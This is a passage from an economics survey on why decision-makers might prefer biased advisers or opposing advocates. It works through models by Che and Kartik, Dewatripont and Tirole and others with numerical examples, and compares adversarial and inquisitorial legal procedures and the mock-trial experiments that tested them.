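Che and Kartik find that for small preference biases, what she gains from the adviser's extra effort and what she loses when he hides findings are of the same order, so a small bias need not help her. In their numerical example, she does worse as the bias grows from zero, then better, and a biased adviser serves her better than a like-minded one only when his bias is about 1.4 or more. Solving their model with the cost function and variances they list, which are also used here, gives a lower threshold of about 0.75, with the same dip before it. Both thresholds are large compared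 with the standard deviation of her prior, which is 0.71. The contractor would have to prefer a wall that is higher than the one she wants by more than her typical error without advice.

A large bias can help because the contractor can hide only so much. However biased he is, he still shows her the high readings, so the harm from hiding levels off. But the more biased he is, the more her suspicion hurts him and the harder he works.

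*Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. An analyst studies several attributes of a problem for a manager whose priorities differ from his. She would most like an analyst who shares her priorities, but if she can't have one, she does better with an analyst who greatly overweights one attribute than with one whose priorities are only mildly distorted. The analyst with mildly distorted priorities learns nothing because he thinks she would overreact to whatever he found, whereas the other at least studies the attribute he cares about.

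### Zealots and sceptics

An adviser can have both kinds of bias at once, and each changes the effect of the other. If he has a preference bias b and a difference of opinion μ, and the mayor sees everything he finds, his gain from a reading has an extra term, 2ρbμ. This term is positive if the biases point in the same direction and negative if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose two contractors both want the wall half a metre higher than the mayor does in every state. One, whom Che and Kartik call a zealot, also expects the evidence to favour a wall half a metre higher than she expects. The other expects it to favour a wall half a metre lower, and they call him a sceptic because he doubts that the facts will support what he wants. The zealot's gain from a reading is 0.472 and he finds one 17.6 per cent of the time. The sceptic's gain is 0.139 and he finds one 6.3 per cent of the time,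 less often than an adviser with no bias. He expects the evidence to count against him, so he works less to find it and leaves the mayor uninformed more often.

The mayor can also choose an adviser whose two biases cancel out. Suppose the hydrologist expects the best wall to be two metres higher than she does, but for any given state wants a wall 1.33 metres lower than she does. Once he has a reading, the biases offset exactly, so he agrees with her about what to build and hides nothing. Before he has one, he still expects the evidence to raise her wall towards what he wants. With all his findings disclosed, he finds a reading about 21 per cent of the time. In practice, an adviser whose biases offset exactly would be hard to find.

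### Who should decide

A common way to motivate an expert is to let him make the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the classic argument. A boss and her subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects. She learns which is best for her with probability E. The subordinate gets b from the project he likes best and a fraction β of b from the one she likes best.

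If she keeps the authority to decide, his research matters only when she has learned nothing, so a successful search is worth (1 − E)b to him. If she delegates the decision to him, it is worth (1 − βE)b, because she can no longer overrule him. When E and β are both one half, delegating raises that value from b/2 to 3b/4. He therefore works harder, but she loses control over which project he picks.

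In that model, a person who knows nothing about the projects chooses none of them, whoever is in charge. The mayor's problem is different because someone has to choose a height even without a reading. If she decides, an uninformed hydrologist has to live with a wall that he thinks is half a metre too low, whereas if he decides, he builds the wall he thinks best and is content with it. Che and Kartik call this complacency. Delegation also makes a reading more useful to him, because he can act on it as he likes, but in their model complacency has the larger effect. The difference between the two effects equals the persuasion motive, μ² − ((1 − ρ)μ)², which he loses when there is nobody left to persuade.

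If the mayor puts the hydrologist in charge, his chance of finding a reading therefore falls back to 7.4 per cent. By her own estimate, her expected loss is then 0.73, compared with 0.48 if she kept the decision and saw his findings, and 0.5 if she had no adviser.

Che and Kartik also let the decision-maker search for herself. If she and her adviser both see whatever either of them finds, she always does better to decide for herself than to delegate to an adviser who disagrees with her. When they differ only in preferences, he puts in the same effort whether or not she delegates, but delegating still means giving up control. If findings are private and she can choose her adviser, she should pick a like-minded one if she delegates, but she does better still by keeping the decision and picking someone who disagrees with her slightly. Dessein's case for delegating to a mildly biased expert does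 not apply here, because in his model the expert already has the information and the decision-maker cannot check what the expert tells her.

Aghion and Tirole anticipated part of this. They concede in a footnote that delegation can reduce the subordinate's effort if he already knows of a project that suits him and harms his boss. They argue that the boss would rule out that project in advance. The mayor could likewise forbid the hydrologist to build at the height he now favours.

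*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) shows that a decision-maker who delegates but limits the agent's choices prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, for a range of cost functions. If the agent's bias is small, the best limits rule out decisions close to the one he would make with no information, so he has to do research to avoid a choice he dislikes. An unbiased agent would make the same uninformed decision as she would, so ruling it out hurts her as much as him when his research fails. A small bias separates their preferred uninformed decisions, which lets her penalise him for staying uninformed with less harm to herself. The rule that she should delegate only to an ally therefore assumes that she does not limit his choices.

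### When she has to take his word

*Producing and manipulating information* (Dur and Swank, 2005) starts from the same problem and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, unbiased advisers work hardest, and policy makers do best to appoint advisers who share their bias but less strongly.

As in Letterie and Swank's model, a project would give the decision-maker h + z and the adviser a + z, where z averages zero, but here neither of them knows z at the start. The adviser always receives a signal of z, which is more likely to be correct the more effort he makes. If it isn't correct, it is pure noise, and he can't tell whether it is correct or noise. The decision-maker can't check the signal, so she gets only a recommendation.

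If the decision-maker follows the adviser's recommendation, he gains from research only if it might change what he recommends. An adviser who strongly favours the project will recommend it after almost any signal, so he has little reason to improve the signal. An adviser with no leaning either way (a = 0) gains the most from research, but he also recommends against some projects that she would want. She therefore has to trade off how hard an adviser works against how often he agrees with her. If her own leaning is exactly zero, the adviser who works hardest also shares her preferences, so she appoints an ally.

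Suppose that z is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, that getting a signal which is correct with probability q reduces the adviser's payoff by q²/6, and that h = 0.2. Without advice, the decision-maker would undertake the project and expect a payoff of 0.2. The middle columns of the table show what she gets from four advisers whose reports she cannot verify.

| Adviser's leaning a | Chance his signal is correct | Her payoff if she takes his word | Chance he finds proof | Her payoff if he must find proof |
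|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (opponent) | 69% | 0.228 | 96% | 0.354 |
| 0 (neutral) | 75% | 0.288 | 72% | 0.315 |
| 0.1 (leans her way, but less) | 74% | 0.294 | 60% | 0.296 |
| 0.2 (ally) | 69% | 0.286 | 48% | 0.277 |

The last two columns come from a variation in the 2003 working paper by Dur and Swank, which borrows a feature of Dewatripont and Tirole's work on paid advocates. In this variation, the adviser's effort determines whether he finds anything, and whatever he finds reveals z to both. If he finds nothing, she undertakes the project. This reverses the ranking. The opponent works hardest, because only evidence can stop a project he dislikes, and the ally is the worst of the four.

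Letting the decision-maker check the evidence does not by itself change the results of Dur and Swank's main model. In a variant of that model, the adviser always has a signal that she can check but he can conceal, and his effort still determines its quality. An adviser who would have recommended against the project now keeps quiet instead, and she takes his silence as the same recommendation.

The two papers therefore disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what an adviser can achieve without working. In Dur and Swank's main model, an adviser with a nearly worthless signal can still recommend the option he prefers, and the decision-maker follows him as long as their views are not too far apart. Like the hydrologist in charge of the wall, he is complacent because the decision is in effect already his. In Che and Kartik's model, and in the variation with proof, the decision-maker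 follows her default if the adviser reports nothing, so he works harder the more he dislikes that default.

Having only two options also matters. In the variation with proof, a preference bias is enough to motivate the adviser even though he can hide nothing, whereas the same kind of bias gave the contractor no extra motivation. Che and Kartik explain that an opponent of the project already faces the outcome he likes least, so evidence can only leave that outcome in place or replace it with one he prefers. A reading about the wall, however, can move the mayor further from the contractor's ideal as easily as closer to it.

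### When he chooses what to look for

All these advisers can choose how hard to look for evidence, but not what kind to look for. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022), the adviser can design any test he likes, though a more informative test takes more effort. There are two possible states and an action that suits each. The adviser and the decision-maker both want the action to match the state, and differ only in their priors. If the adviser thinks one state is more likely, he concentrates on recognising it and gives less attention to the other. If he is almost certain, he does no research.

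The best agent then leans the same way as she does, but is less sure. If she gives one state probability m, she should hire someone who gives it

√m / (√m + √(1 − m)).

A decision-maker who gives the likelier of two states a probability of 0.7 does best with an agent who gives it about 0.6. In one example where information is moderately hard to get, an agent who shares her belief acts correctly 95 per cent of the time in the likelier state but only 56 per cent of the time in the other. An agent who starts at 0.6 acts correctly 90 and 73 per cent of the time, which by her estimate raises the overall chance of a right decision from 83 to 85 per cent. An agent who starts at 0.5 does the most research, but she gains no more from him than from the agent who shares her belief, because he doesn't favour the likelier state enough.

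This is the same advice as Dur and Swank's, except that the disagreement is now about beliefs rather than preferences. It holds whether she lets the agent decide or asks him for a recommendation. Some agents who lean the other way do research and still leave her worse off than if she had followed her own prior.

Ilinov and colleagues suspect that Che and Kartik's result depends on giving the adviser only one kind of signal to find. With a wider choice, they suggest, an adviser who disagrees with the mayor would probably look for different evidence, chosen to persuade her, and not necessarily for more of it. They do not prove this. Che and Kartik do allow for an adviser who can work harder to get a more precise reading, and find that the persuasion motive remains, but his reading is equally precise whether the best wall is high or low. If the hydrologist could choose a survey that was good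 at showing the need for a high wall but poor at showing that a low one would be enough, the mayor could no longer assume that his extra work was helping her.

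## Contrarian and conformist advisers compared

Calvert's argument favours an adviser who leans towards the decision-maker's default, while the argument from effort often favours one who leans against it. *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compares the two kinds of adviser, both of whom have a preference bias. Which one serves the decision-maker better depends on the shape of her prior, what sort of information the adviser can get, and whether she can check it.

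An example with invented numbers illustrates each result. The mayor is again deciding whether to build a flood barrier, but this time the state x is the barrier's net benefit to the city, in millions. She wants to build whenever x is above zero. Her prior is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so her default is to build.

She can ask the contractor or the budget officer. Both care about the city's net benefit, but the contractor also gains 0.5 million if she builds, while the officer's dislike of building is equivalent to losing 0.5 million. The contractor therefore wants the barrier whenever x is above −0.5, and the officer only when x is above 0.5. Given her default, the contractor is the conformist and the officer is the contrarian.

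### Where an informed adviser goes wrong

Evans and Reiche's first result covers experts who know the state or can easily learn it in fine detail. If the state has a symmetric distribution, the conformist is better when the distribution has one peak, and the contrarian is better when it has two.

Suppose both men know x, and the mayor has to rely on their advice. Each misleads her only when the decision is close. The contractor recommends barriers that would lose the city up to 0.5 million, and the officer rejects barriers that would gain it up to 0.5 million. If f is the density of x and b is the size of the bias, her expected loss is the integral of |x|f(x) from −b to 0 if the contractor advises her, and from 0 to b if the officer does.

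The two ranges are equally wide, and a mistake at a given distance from zero costs her the same on either side, so the only difference is how often x falls in each range. Her prior peaks at 1, so a small gain is more likely than a small loss. The officer gives her bad advice 15 per cent of the time and the contractor 9 per cent. Her expected loss, compared with always making the right decision, is about 0.040 million with the officer and 0.021 million with the contractor. Without advice it would be 0.083 million.

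The direction of the bias matters less when the bias is small. Her loss is then close to f(0)b²/2 with either man, and the gap between them shrinks with b³. At a bias of 0.1, her loss is about 14 per cent larger with the officer than with the contractor, while at 0.5 it is nearly twice as large. The contractor would need a bias of about 0.79 to cause her as much loss as the officer does at 0.5.

The decision-maker may also ignore the officer altogether. When he says "don't build", she learns only that x is below 0.5. On average, such barriers lose 0.14 million, just enough to change her mind. If his bias were above about 0.7, the barriers he rejected would be worth building on average, and she would ignore him. The contractor's "don't build" always persuades her, as in Calvert's model.

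Now suppose that barriers like this one usually turn out to be either clearly worthwhile or clearly a waste. Her prior is an equal mix of two bell curves, centred on 1.5 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. It is symmetric around 0.25, so she would still build by default, but very few barriers are worth about that much. The officer's mistakes, between 0 and 0.5, fall in this rare range, while the contractor's fall closer to the centre of the curve at −1, where barriers are more common. The officer is now wrong 2 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of about 0.005 million, and the contractor 7 per cent of the time, for about 0.021 million.

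In both cases, which adviser is better depends on whether the density is rising or falling at zero, the point where she is indifferent about building. With two peaks, the density falls at zero only if zero lies between the lower peak and the trough. If both peaks were well above zero, the density would be rising there and the contractor would again be the better adviser.

A decision that depends on many small considerations will probably have a single peak, while one that depends on a single large fact, such as whether a major flood is coming, is more likely to have two. The mayor's decision about the barrier could well be the second kind. If so, she should listen to the budget officer, even though both men know everything.

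An ally, meaning an informed adviser with no bias, would make no mistakes, so the decision-maker would still do best with one. The first result ranks only the biased advisers she might have to use if no ally is available.

### What each adviser would pay to find out

The second result reverses the ranking for single-peaked priors. Evans and Reiche find that if the expert has to acquire his information and can get only coarse information, the contrarian acquires more on average and is therefore the better choice.

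Suppose neither man knows x, but either can pay for a survey that shows only whether the barrier would gain or lose money. Without the survey, the mayor builds. The survey predicts a loss 16 per cent of the time, and this stops a barrier that would have lost 0.525 million on average. The survey is therefore worth 0.083 million to someone with the mayor's preferences. It is worth 0.163 million to the officer, because a predicted loss also spares him a barrier he dislikes. It is worth only 0.004 million to the contractor, because he loses the job if the survey predicts a loss. At any price between 0.004 and 0.163 million, the officer buys the survey and the contractor doesn't.

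Both men would report the result honestly, so the survey is equally useful to her whoever buys it. The officer was the worse adviser before because he made mistakes on close calls. He no longer makes them because he can't tell which calls are close.

An adviser gains most from information when he would otherwise be nearly indifferent. The mayor expects the barrier to be worth 1 million, so her default is to build it. After adjusting for each adviser's bias, it is worth 1.5 million to the contractor and 0.5 million to the officer, so the officer is closer to indifference. A contrarian is always closer to indifference than a conformist with an equally large bias, because a bias against the default offsets some of the reasons for it instead of adding to them.

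The officer also stays honest at larger biases than the contractor. With a bias above 0.525, the contractor would recommend the barrier even after bad news, since he would still gain on average. The officer would recommend the barrier after good news until his bias reached about 1.29, because a barrier that passes the survey is worth 1.29 million on average. According to Ball and Gao, Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016) similarly found that a more biased adviser may acquire more information.

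The difference in motivation also explains why the first result requires fine information to be cheap. Suppose either man could pay to learn x exactly. Learning it would be worth 0.029 million to the contractor and 0.198 million to the officer. If it costs less than 0.029 million, both pay, and the contractor's advice is better. If it costs between 0.029 and 0.198 million, only the officer pays. The mayor then loses 0.040 million with the officer and 0.083 million with the contractor, who knows no more than she does.

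In that range the officer can be more useful to her than an unbiased adviser, who would pay at most 0.083 million to learn x. Above that price the unbiased adviser would stay uninformed, but the officer would still pay, and would mislead her only about barriers that were barely worth building.

### What silence leads to

In Evans and Reiche's third setting, information is verifiable. They find that the contrarian has less incentive to hide evidence that goes against him, and is again the better choice.

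The reason is that the mayor follows her default if the adviser says nothing. Suppose he may have a report that proves the value of x, but she can't tell whether he has one. If he shows her nothing, she builds.

If the contractor has a report showing that the barrier would lose 0.3 million, he hides it, because she will build unless she sees it. If the officer has a report showing that the barrier would gain 0.3 million, he would like to stop it, but hiding the report wouldn't help because she builds whether or not she sees it. When his report shows a loss, he wants her to see it, so he never hides anything that would change her decision.

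Suppose each man has a report with probability 0.8. With the officer, her expected loss is about 0.017 million, all of it from the times when he has no report. With the contractor, the reports he hides raise the loss by 0.016 million to 0.033 million. If she could not check their evidence, her expected loss would still be 0.033 million with the contractor, but it would be 0.048 million with the officer. Being able to check the evidence therefore makes the officer much more useful but does not improve the contractor's advice.

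She knows that the contractor may be hiding bad news. But he also says nothing when he has no report, and in that case she should build. Even if he always shows her good reports, his silence would stop her from building only if she were at least 98 per cent sure that he had a report.

The officer is perfectly candid only because there are just two options. In Che and Kartik's model, where the mayor can choose any height for a wall, even an adviser who dislikes her default hides some readings. Evans and Reiche claim only that the contrarian hides less than the conformist.

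The officer also has more reason to look for evidence. If the mayor checks whatever he shows her, a report on x is worth 0.163 million to him, 0.083 million to an ally and 0.029 million to the contractor. He would pay somewhat less than if she took his word, because he can no longer block a barrier that is barely worth building, but he would still pay nearly twice as much as the ally. In Dur and Swank's variation with proof, the opponent worked harder than the ally for the same reason.

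An ally would also work harder if the default were worse for him. Ball and Gao credit Li (2001) and Gerardi and Yariv (2008) with showing that an undesirable default can encourage people to acquire information. If the mayor could commit to building nothing without a report, an ally would pay up to 1.08 million for one. But whenever he failed to find one, she would have to give up a barrier she expects to be worth 1 million. She would be tempted to build it anyway, and an ally who foresaw this would not believe the threat. The mayor doesn't need to threaten the budget officer, because he already dislikes what she would do without evidence.

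### When the adviser chooses which mistakes to avoid

In these examples, an adviser can decide whether to gather information but not what it will be about. Ilinov and colleagues let him design his own test in the two-state model described earlier. They find that the decision-maker's best agent leans the same way as she does but is less sure. They also prove that, for any difference in beliefs in their model, some preference bias produces the same choices, so their result also applies to conformists and contrarians.

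If the adviser shares the decision-maker's beliefs, the best preference bias for him to have is a small one against her default. Suppose, as before, that she gives the likelier state a probability of 0.7 and that information is moderately hard to get. A right decision is worth 1 to each of them, and the adviser also gets a bonus whenever she takes the option he favours. The table shows the model's results for five sizes of bonus.

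| Adviser's bias | Right in the likelier state | Right in the other state | Right overall, by her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 for her default | 98% | 30% | 78% |
| None (ally) | 95% | 56% | 83% |
| 0.17 against her default | 91% | 72% | 85% |
| 0.34 against her default | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.59 against her default | 60% | 94% | 70% |

The ally focuses on the likelier state, which Ilinov and colleagues call confirmatory learning, and so favours the decision-maker's default. A small bias against the default makes an adviser research more and pay more attention to the other state, and they show that this always leaves her better off overall. A conformist favours the default even more than the ally does, and with a bias of about 0.31 or more he does no research.

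The contrarian's advantage over the ally disappears at a bias of 0.34, and at 0.59 the decision-maker would do just as well to follow her default. These limits exist because the adviser chooses what to learn. If he could only learn the state exactly or learn nothing, his findings would be equally useful to her whatever his bias, so she would want the adviser most motivated to search. He would have a bias of 0.4 against her default, which would make him indifferent between the two options without information. When he can design his own test, that much bias makes him too willing to miss the more likely state, and she does better with the ally.

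When there are more than two options, the best adviser is also more open to unlikely ones than an adviser who shares the decision-maker's beliefs. If she thinks three options have chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent of being right, the like-minded adviser never recommends the third. Her best adviser, facing the same cost of information, initially gives it a 19 per cent chance and sometimes finds that it is right. In general, the best adviser considers at least as many options as the like-minded one.

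In the model of Ilinov and colleagues, the decision-maker cannot get the same benefit by forbidding her default option. Each option is either right or wrong, and the default is the most likely to be right, so she loses more by banning it than she gains from the extra research. A ban can work in Ball and Gao's model because the agent can still choose something close to the default.

The model also leaves out the main argument for a conformist. With two states and a fixed reward for being right, no decision is close, and a fully informed adviser with a bias below 1 would never mislead the decision-maker. The contrarian's small advantage in the table comes entirely from what he chooses to learn. If many decisions were close, as they are with a single-peaked prior, she would have to weigh that advantage against the times he would deliberately mislead her.

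The table below shows the better adviser under each condition. In the first four rows, the conformist and the contrarian are equally biased, and the decision-maker knows which way each leans.

| Condition | Better adviser | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| He knows the state, or can learn it in detail cheaply; symmetric prior with one peak | Conformist | Fewer close calls fall on his side |
| The same, but the prior has two peaks and she is indifferent between the lower peak and the trough | Contrarian | His mistakes fall where the state rarely lies |
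| He can get only coarse information, at a cost | Contrarian | He acquires more of it on average |
| He can hide evidence but not fake it | Contrarian | Silence leaves her at a default he dislikes |
| He designs his own research, and there are two states | Mild contrarian, ahead of the ally | He pays more attention to the less likely state |

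## Opposing advocates before a judge

Courts create bias on purpose, whereas the advisers discussed so far were already biased when they came to the decision-maker. Each party to a dispute hires a lawyer who could just as easily have worked for the other side, and whose job is then to win. In the adversarial procedure, which English-speaking countries favour, the two sides gather and present the evidence on which the judge decides. In the inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, the judge takes a much larger part in the investigation.

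Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that a neutral investigator can be much harder to motivate than two partisans, even though he looks like the better source because he has no reason to prefer either verdict.

### One investigator or two advocates

In their model, the decision-maker can favour one cause, favour the other, or keep the status quo. For example, a judge might divide a disputed sum between a claimant and a defendant. If she sees evidence for only one of them, she awards that person everything. If she sees no evidence, or evidence on both sides, she keeps the status quo, which is an equal split. Searching for one side's evidence takes effort worth K and succeeds with probability x. The two searches are independent, and nobody can hide or forge evidence.

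The judge cannot observe an investigator's effort, and good evidence cannot be defined precisely enough in a contract to pay for it directly, so his pay can depend only on her decision. If an equal split earned a reward, he could collect it by doing nothing. A single investigator should therefore earn his reward, w, only when she decides on something other than an equal split.

Suppose x is 0.4. If the investigator makes one search, he earns the reward with probability 0.4. If he makes both, he earns it only when exactly one succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. The second search costs him K and raises his chance of the reward by only 0.08, so he will make it only if w is at least 12.5K. In general, the reward must be

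w = K/[x(1 − 2x)].

At 12.5K he receives 6K on average for work that costs him 2K, which leaves him a surplus of 4K.

Now suppose each side has an advocate who earns a reward only if his side gets everything. If both advocates search, each wins with probability 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. An advocate who doesn't search never wins. Each therefore needs a reward of K/[x(1 − x)], or about 4.2K, which on average just covers his effort. The same evidence now costs 2K on average instead of 6K.

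| Chance x that a search succeeds | Reward for a single investigator | His surplus | Reward for each advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5K | 0.25K | 11.1K |
| 0.2 | 8.3K | 0.67K | 6.3K |
| 0.3 | 8.3K | 1.5K | 4.8K |
| 0.4 | 12.5K | 4K | 4.2K |
| 0.5 | none is enough | – | 4K |

When evidence is hard to find, the two arrangements cost nearly the same, because two searches rarely both succeed. If each search has a 0.5 or higher chance of success, the second is at least as likely to lose the investigator his reward as to win it, so no payment tied to the decision will make one person do both. The figures for chances below 0.5 assume that he commits to both searches at once. If he could see the result of the first before starting the second, he would stop if the first found anything, however large the reward.

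Like the contrarian adviser in Evans and Reiche's model, an advocate makes an effort because he dislikes the default. The single investigator dislikes it too, but a second discovery would lead back to the default.

This argument applies to a hired neutral investigator, but not to an ally who cares about a correct ruling. An ally would want the judge to know about evidence on both sides, even if it left her view unchanged. The argument also assumes that the judge can't pay for each piece of evidence separately. If she could pay 2.5K for each piece, one person would make both searches and earn no surplus.

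Kusterer (2014), in *Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents*, reports an experiment, run with Hoppe, that tests this mechanism on sales representatives instead of lawyers. The 474 participants, all students in Cologne, played merchants and their agents. Promoting a product cost an agent 2 euros and raised its chance of selling by 50 percentage points. In half the treatments, it also lowered the other product's chance by 30 points. When the products competed, a single agent promoted both in 37 per cent of cases, while two agents with one product each did so in 75 per cent. When the products did not compete, a single agent promoted both in 88 per cent of cases, so the amount of work does not explain the lower rate under competition.

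The merchants with competing products earned no more with two agents than with one, though. Their average profit was 7.20 euros with two and 7.50 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They offered the two agents more in total than the theory requires, and some single agents who received a generous offer promoted both products, against their own interest.

### Evidence that arrives over time

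In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the advocates search once and at the same time. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives them two periods, and the advocates then also earn a surplus. If the claimant's advocate finds evidence in the first period, his opponent can achieve an equal split at best, so a reward for outright victory no longer motivates him. To keep the opponent searching, the judge must also reward a split, which means the opponent is sometimes paid for doing nothing.

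For example, suppose evidence for each side exists with probability 0.8 and a search finds existing evidence half the time. The first search succeeds with probability 0.4, as before, but after a failure the next one succeeds with probability only one third. Each advocate now needs 3K for a split and 6K for a win, by the formulas of Beniers and colleagues, which gives him a surplus of 1.4K.

The surplus disappears if the advocates take turns, because the second one's contract can depend on what the first has found. The defendant's advocate earns 2.5K for bringing the judge back to a split if the claimant's advocate has found evidence, and 2.5K for winning outright if not. But each side gets one period instead of two, so the judge must accept less evidence or a longer process. Beniers and colleagues see this pattern in European budgets, where spending ministries first argue for more money and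 the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut.

Taking turns can also save effort when there are only two options and the decision-maker leans towards one. Beniers and colleagues describe Rotemberg and Saloner's 1995 model of a firm inclined to extend its existing production. The sales department, which wants a new product, searches first. The production department has no reason to search unless sales finds something, because it gets its way by default.

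### Rich and poor advocates

An advocate is useful only if winning is worth the effort to him, and the two sides of a real dispute seldom have equal stakes or resources. Another chapter of Kusterer's thesis, written with Gössl and Wambach, considers a merger. The firms look for arguments in its favour and a regulator looks for arguments against it, but the firms stand to gain far more from winning. The judge will rule on three issues. On each issue, an argument in favour and an argument against each exist with some probability, independently of one another.

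Suppose this probability is 0.3, and the regulator values blocking the merger at eight times the cost of one search. The firms investigate all three issues. If the regulator did the same, his third search would add 11 percentage points to his chance of winning, which isn't worth its cost. In one equilibrium he investigates nothing, and the judge hears only the firms' case. She allows for this, but still approves some mergers she should block.

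If the judge refuses to hear evidence on one of the issues, the regulator's last search adds 14 points, and he is willing to investigate both of the others. Although she ignores a third of the case, the average harm from wrong rulings falls by about a fifth. Getting the regulator to search fully on two issues instead of not searching at all does not help if arguments are rare (a probability below about 0.27) or very common (above about 0.73), because the judge then loses more by ignoring the third issue than she gains from hearing both sides on the other two.

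The state can also control spending on the investigation, as it does under the inquisitorial procedure. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower cost to society. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because under the adversarial one the parties' wealth limits what they can investigate, which can make the results inefficient and very unequal.

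Critics also object that opposing advocates waste effort by cancelling each other out. In the example with x = 0.4, both advocates find evidence 16 per cent of the time, and the judge then chooses the same split she would have chosen with no evidence. Their effort isn't wasted, because either piece of evidence alone would have led her to the wrong award. The objection is stronger where spending buys influence without uncovering any evidence.

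In a laboratory experiment, 234 students were paired to contest a malpractice claim worth 100 points. The side in the right received a head start, which was added to its spending, and the side with the higher total won. A head start of 20 represented a court that leaves the case to the parties. Each side then spent 53 points on average, so together they spent more than the claim was worth. A head start of 70 represented a judge who investigates the case herself. Average spending was then 41 points per side, and defendants who had taken proper care won more often. The design includes the costs of a contest but leaves out the benefit that Dewatripont and Tirole describe, because the judge could not learn anything new from the parties' spending. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2009) consider a related waste, in which the parties pay to misrepresent evidence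 in their own favour.

### Parties who already know the facts

The parties to a dispute often do not need to search for evidence, because they were present at the events. The judge then has to get them to disclose what they have. With only one interested party, she has to consider his motives and draw conclusions from his silence, as the mayor did with the engineer who had a survey.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) compares a sophisticated decision-maker, who draws conclusions from what the parties withhold, with an unsophisticated one, who learns only what somebody shows her. It shows that even the unsophisticated one can learn everything relevant when the parties' interests are opposed. Suppose the damage in a case is 60, and both parties have documents that prove it. The claimant will produce them if the judge would otherwise award 50, and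 the defendant will if she would otherwise award 70. Whatever mistake she is about to make, one of them gains by correcting it. Proposals for debate between AI systems rest on a similar idea.

The result depends on evidence that the judge can check, since she cannot tell which party is right if they merely assert different figures. Both parties must also have that evidence. If only the claimant knows that the damage was 40 and the judge is about to award 50, he will keep quiet and nobody will correct her. Finally, the parties' interests must conflict over every fact that matters. Two companies that fixed prices together may fight over a contract but still agree to keep the price-fixing out of court.

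Gentzkow and Kamenica later found that when several people try to persuade the same audience, adding persuaders or making their preferences less aligned cannot reduce the information they reveal. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates also can't leave the research to one another, unlike Kartik, Lee and Suen's experts, because each is the only one looking for evidence for their side.

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares hearing from opposing parties with relying on a neutral arbitrator's own inquiry. It finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because it lets her choose which of them has to prove his case.

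Suppose, using invented numbers, that the claimant and the defendant are equally likely to be in the right. A neutral inquirer finds proof 60 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses, so he is right 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose the judge relies on the parties instead. A claimant in the right can prove it 80 per cent of the time and a defendant in the right 40 per cent of the time, so the average is again 60 per cent. Each party shows proof only if it helps him.

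If neither advocate shows any proof, the judge should count that against the claimant, who would probably have had proof if he were right. The chance that he is right has fallen to 25 per cent, so she rules for the defendant. She is wrong only when the claimant is right but can't prove it, which happens in 10 per cent of all cases. By contrast, she can't infer anything about who is right from the inquirer's failure to find proof.

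With these numbers, the judge gains because one party is better informed than the other. If each party had proof with probability 0.6, she would be right 80 per cent of the time, the same as with the inquirer. In a 1996 working paper, Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns from information. In this example too, for the same total chance of proof, she does better when one party has most of it. But she must know which party is better informed. If she wrongly put the burden of proof on the defendant, she would be right only 70 per cent of the time, less often than with the inquirer.

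The comparison can also depend on how much evidence the parties leave out. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, assume that an inquisitorial court averages all the evidence it gathers, while an adversarial court sees only the most favourable piece from each side. They find that neither court is always better. Suppose there are ten measurements of the damage, and the adversarial judge takes the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. Her estimate has nearly twice the variance of the ten-measurement average if the errors follow a bell curve, but less than half the variance if every error within fixed limits is equally likely.

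### Mock trials

Thibaut, a psychologist, and Walker, a law professor, began testing such claims in the early 1970s. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a case about whether a man was defending himself when he stabbed a friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down. The students spent points to get facts, with each additional fact taking more points, and then chose which facts to pass on. Half were told to win for a client and expected their earnings to depend partly on the verdict. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

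The partisans searched harder than the court's helpers only when they were losing. When just a quarter of the facts they found favoured their side, they bought 26 facts on average, while the helpers bought 20. When half or three quarters were favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates work because they dislike the judge's default decision, so an attorney who expects to win has less reason to search.

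The partisans also withheld nearly everything that hurt their client. On a scale from 0 (passing on the same mix of facts they had found) to 1 (passing on the most favourable mix possible), they averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the condition. The helpers never averaged above 0.15. Partisans were a little more open when they thought their opponent was a partisan too.

A judge may get an inaccurate picture even when both sides select their facts. When only a quarter of the facts favoured one side, that side's partisan attorney bought 27.5 facts against a partisan opponent, and an attorney in the opponent's position bought 17. If each had passed on only the favourable facts, about 35 per cent of what the judge heard would have supported the weaker side, rather than 25 per cent, so the extra work by that side's attorney would have made the case look closer than it was.

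Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review* (1977), doubt that the extra diligence would persist outside the laboratory. Each student had a single case. A public defender with dozens might stop investigating a hopeless one, try for a plea bargain and spend the time on a client he could help. They also suggest a reason why partisans were more open with each other. A lawyer who expects his opponent to reveal a damaging fact may do less harm to his case by mentioning it first.

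Diamond and Zeisel describe another of these experiments, in which everyone heard the same 50 facts, half of them suggesting that the defendant had acted lawfully. Some participants had first heard about similar cases in which the conduct was mostly unlawful. These cases affected their verdicts more when one person presented all the facts than when a prosecutor and a defender presented half each. The advocates added no information, so the benefit came from how people listened. Diamond and Zeisel think listeners may examine a partisan's claims more critically than those of someone they consider balanced.

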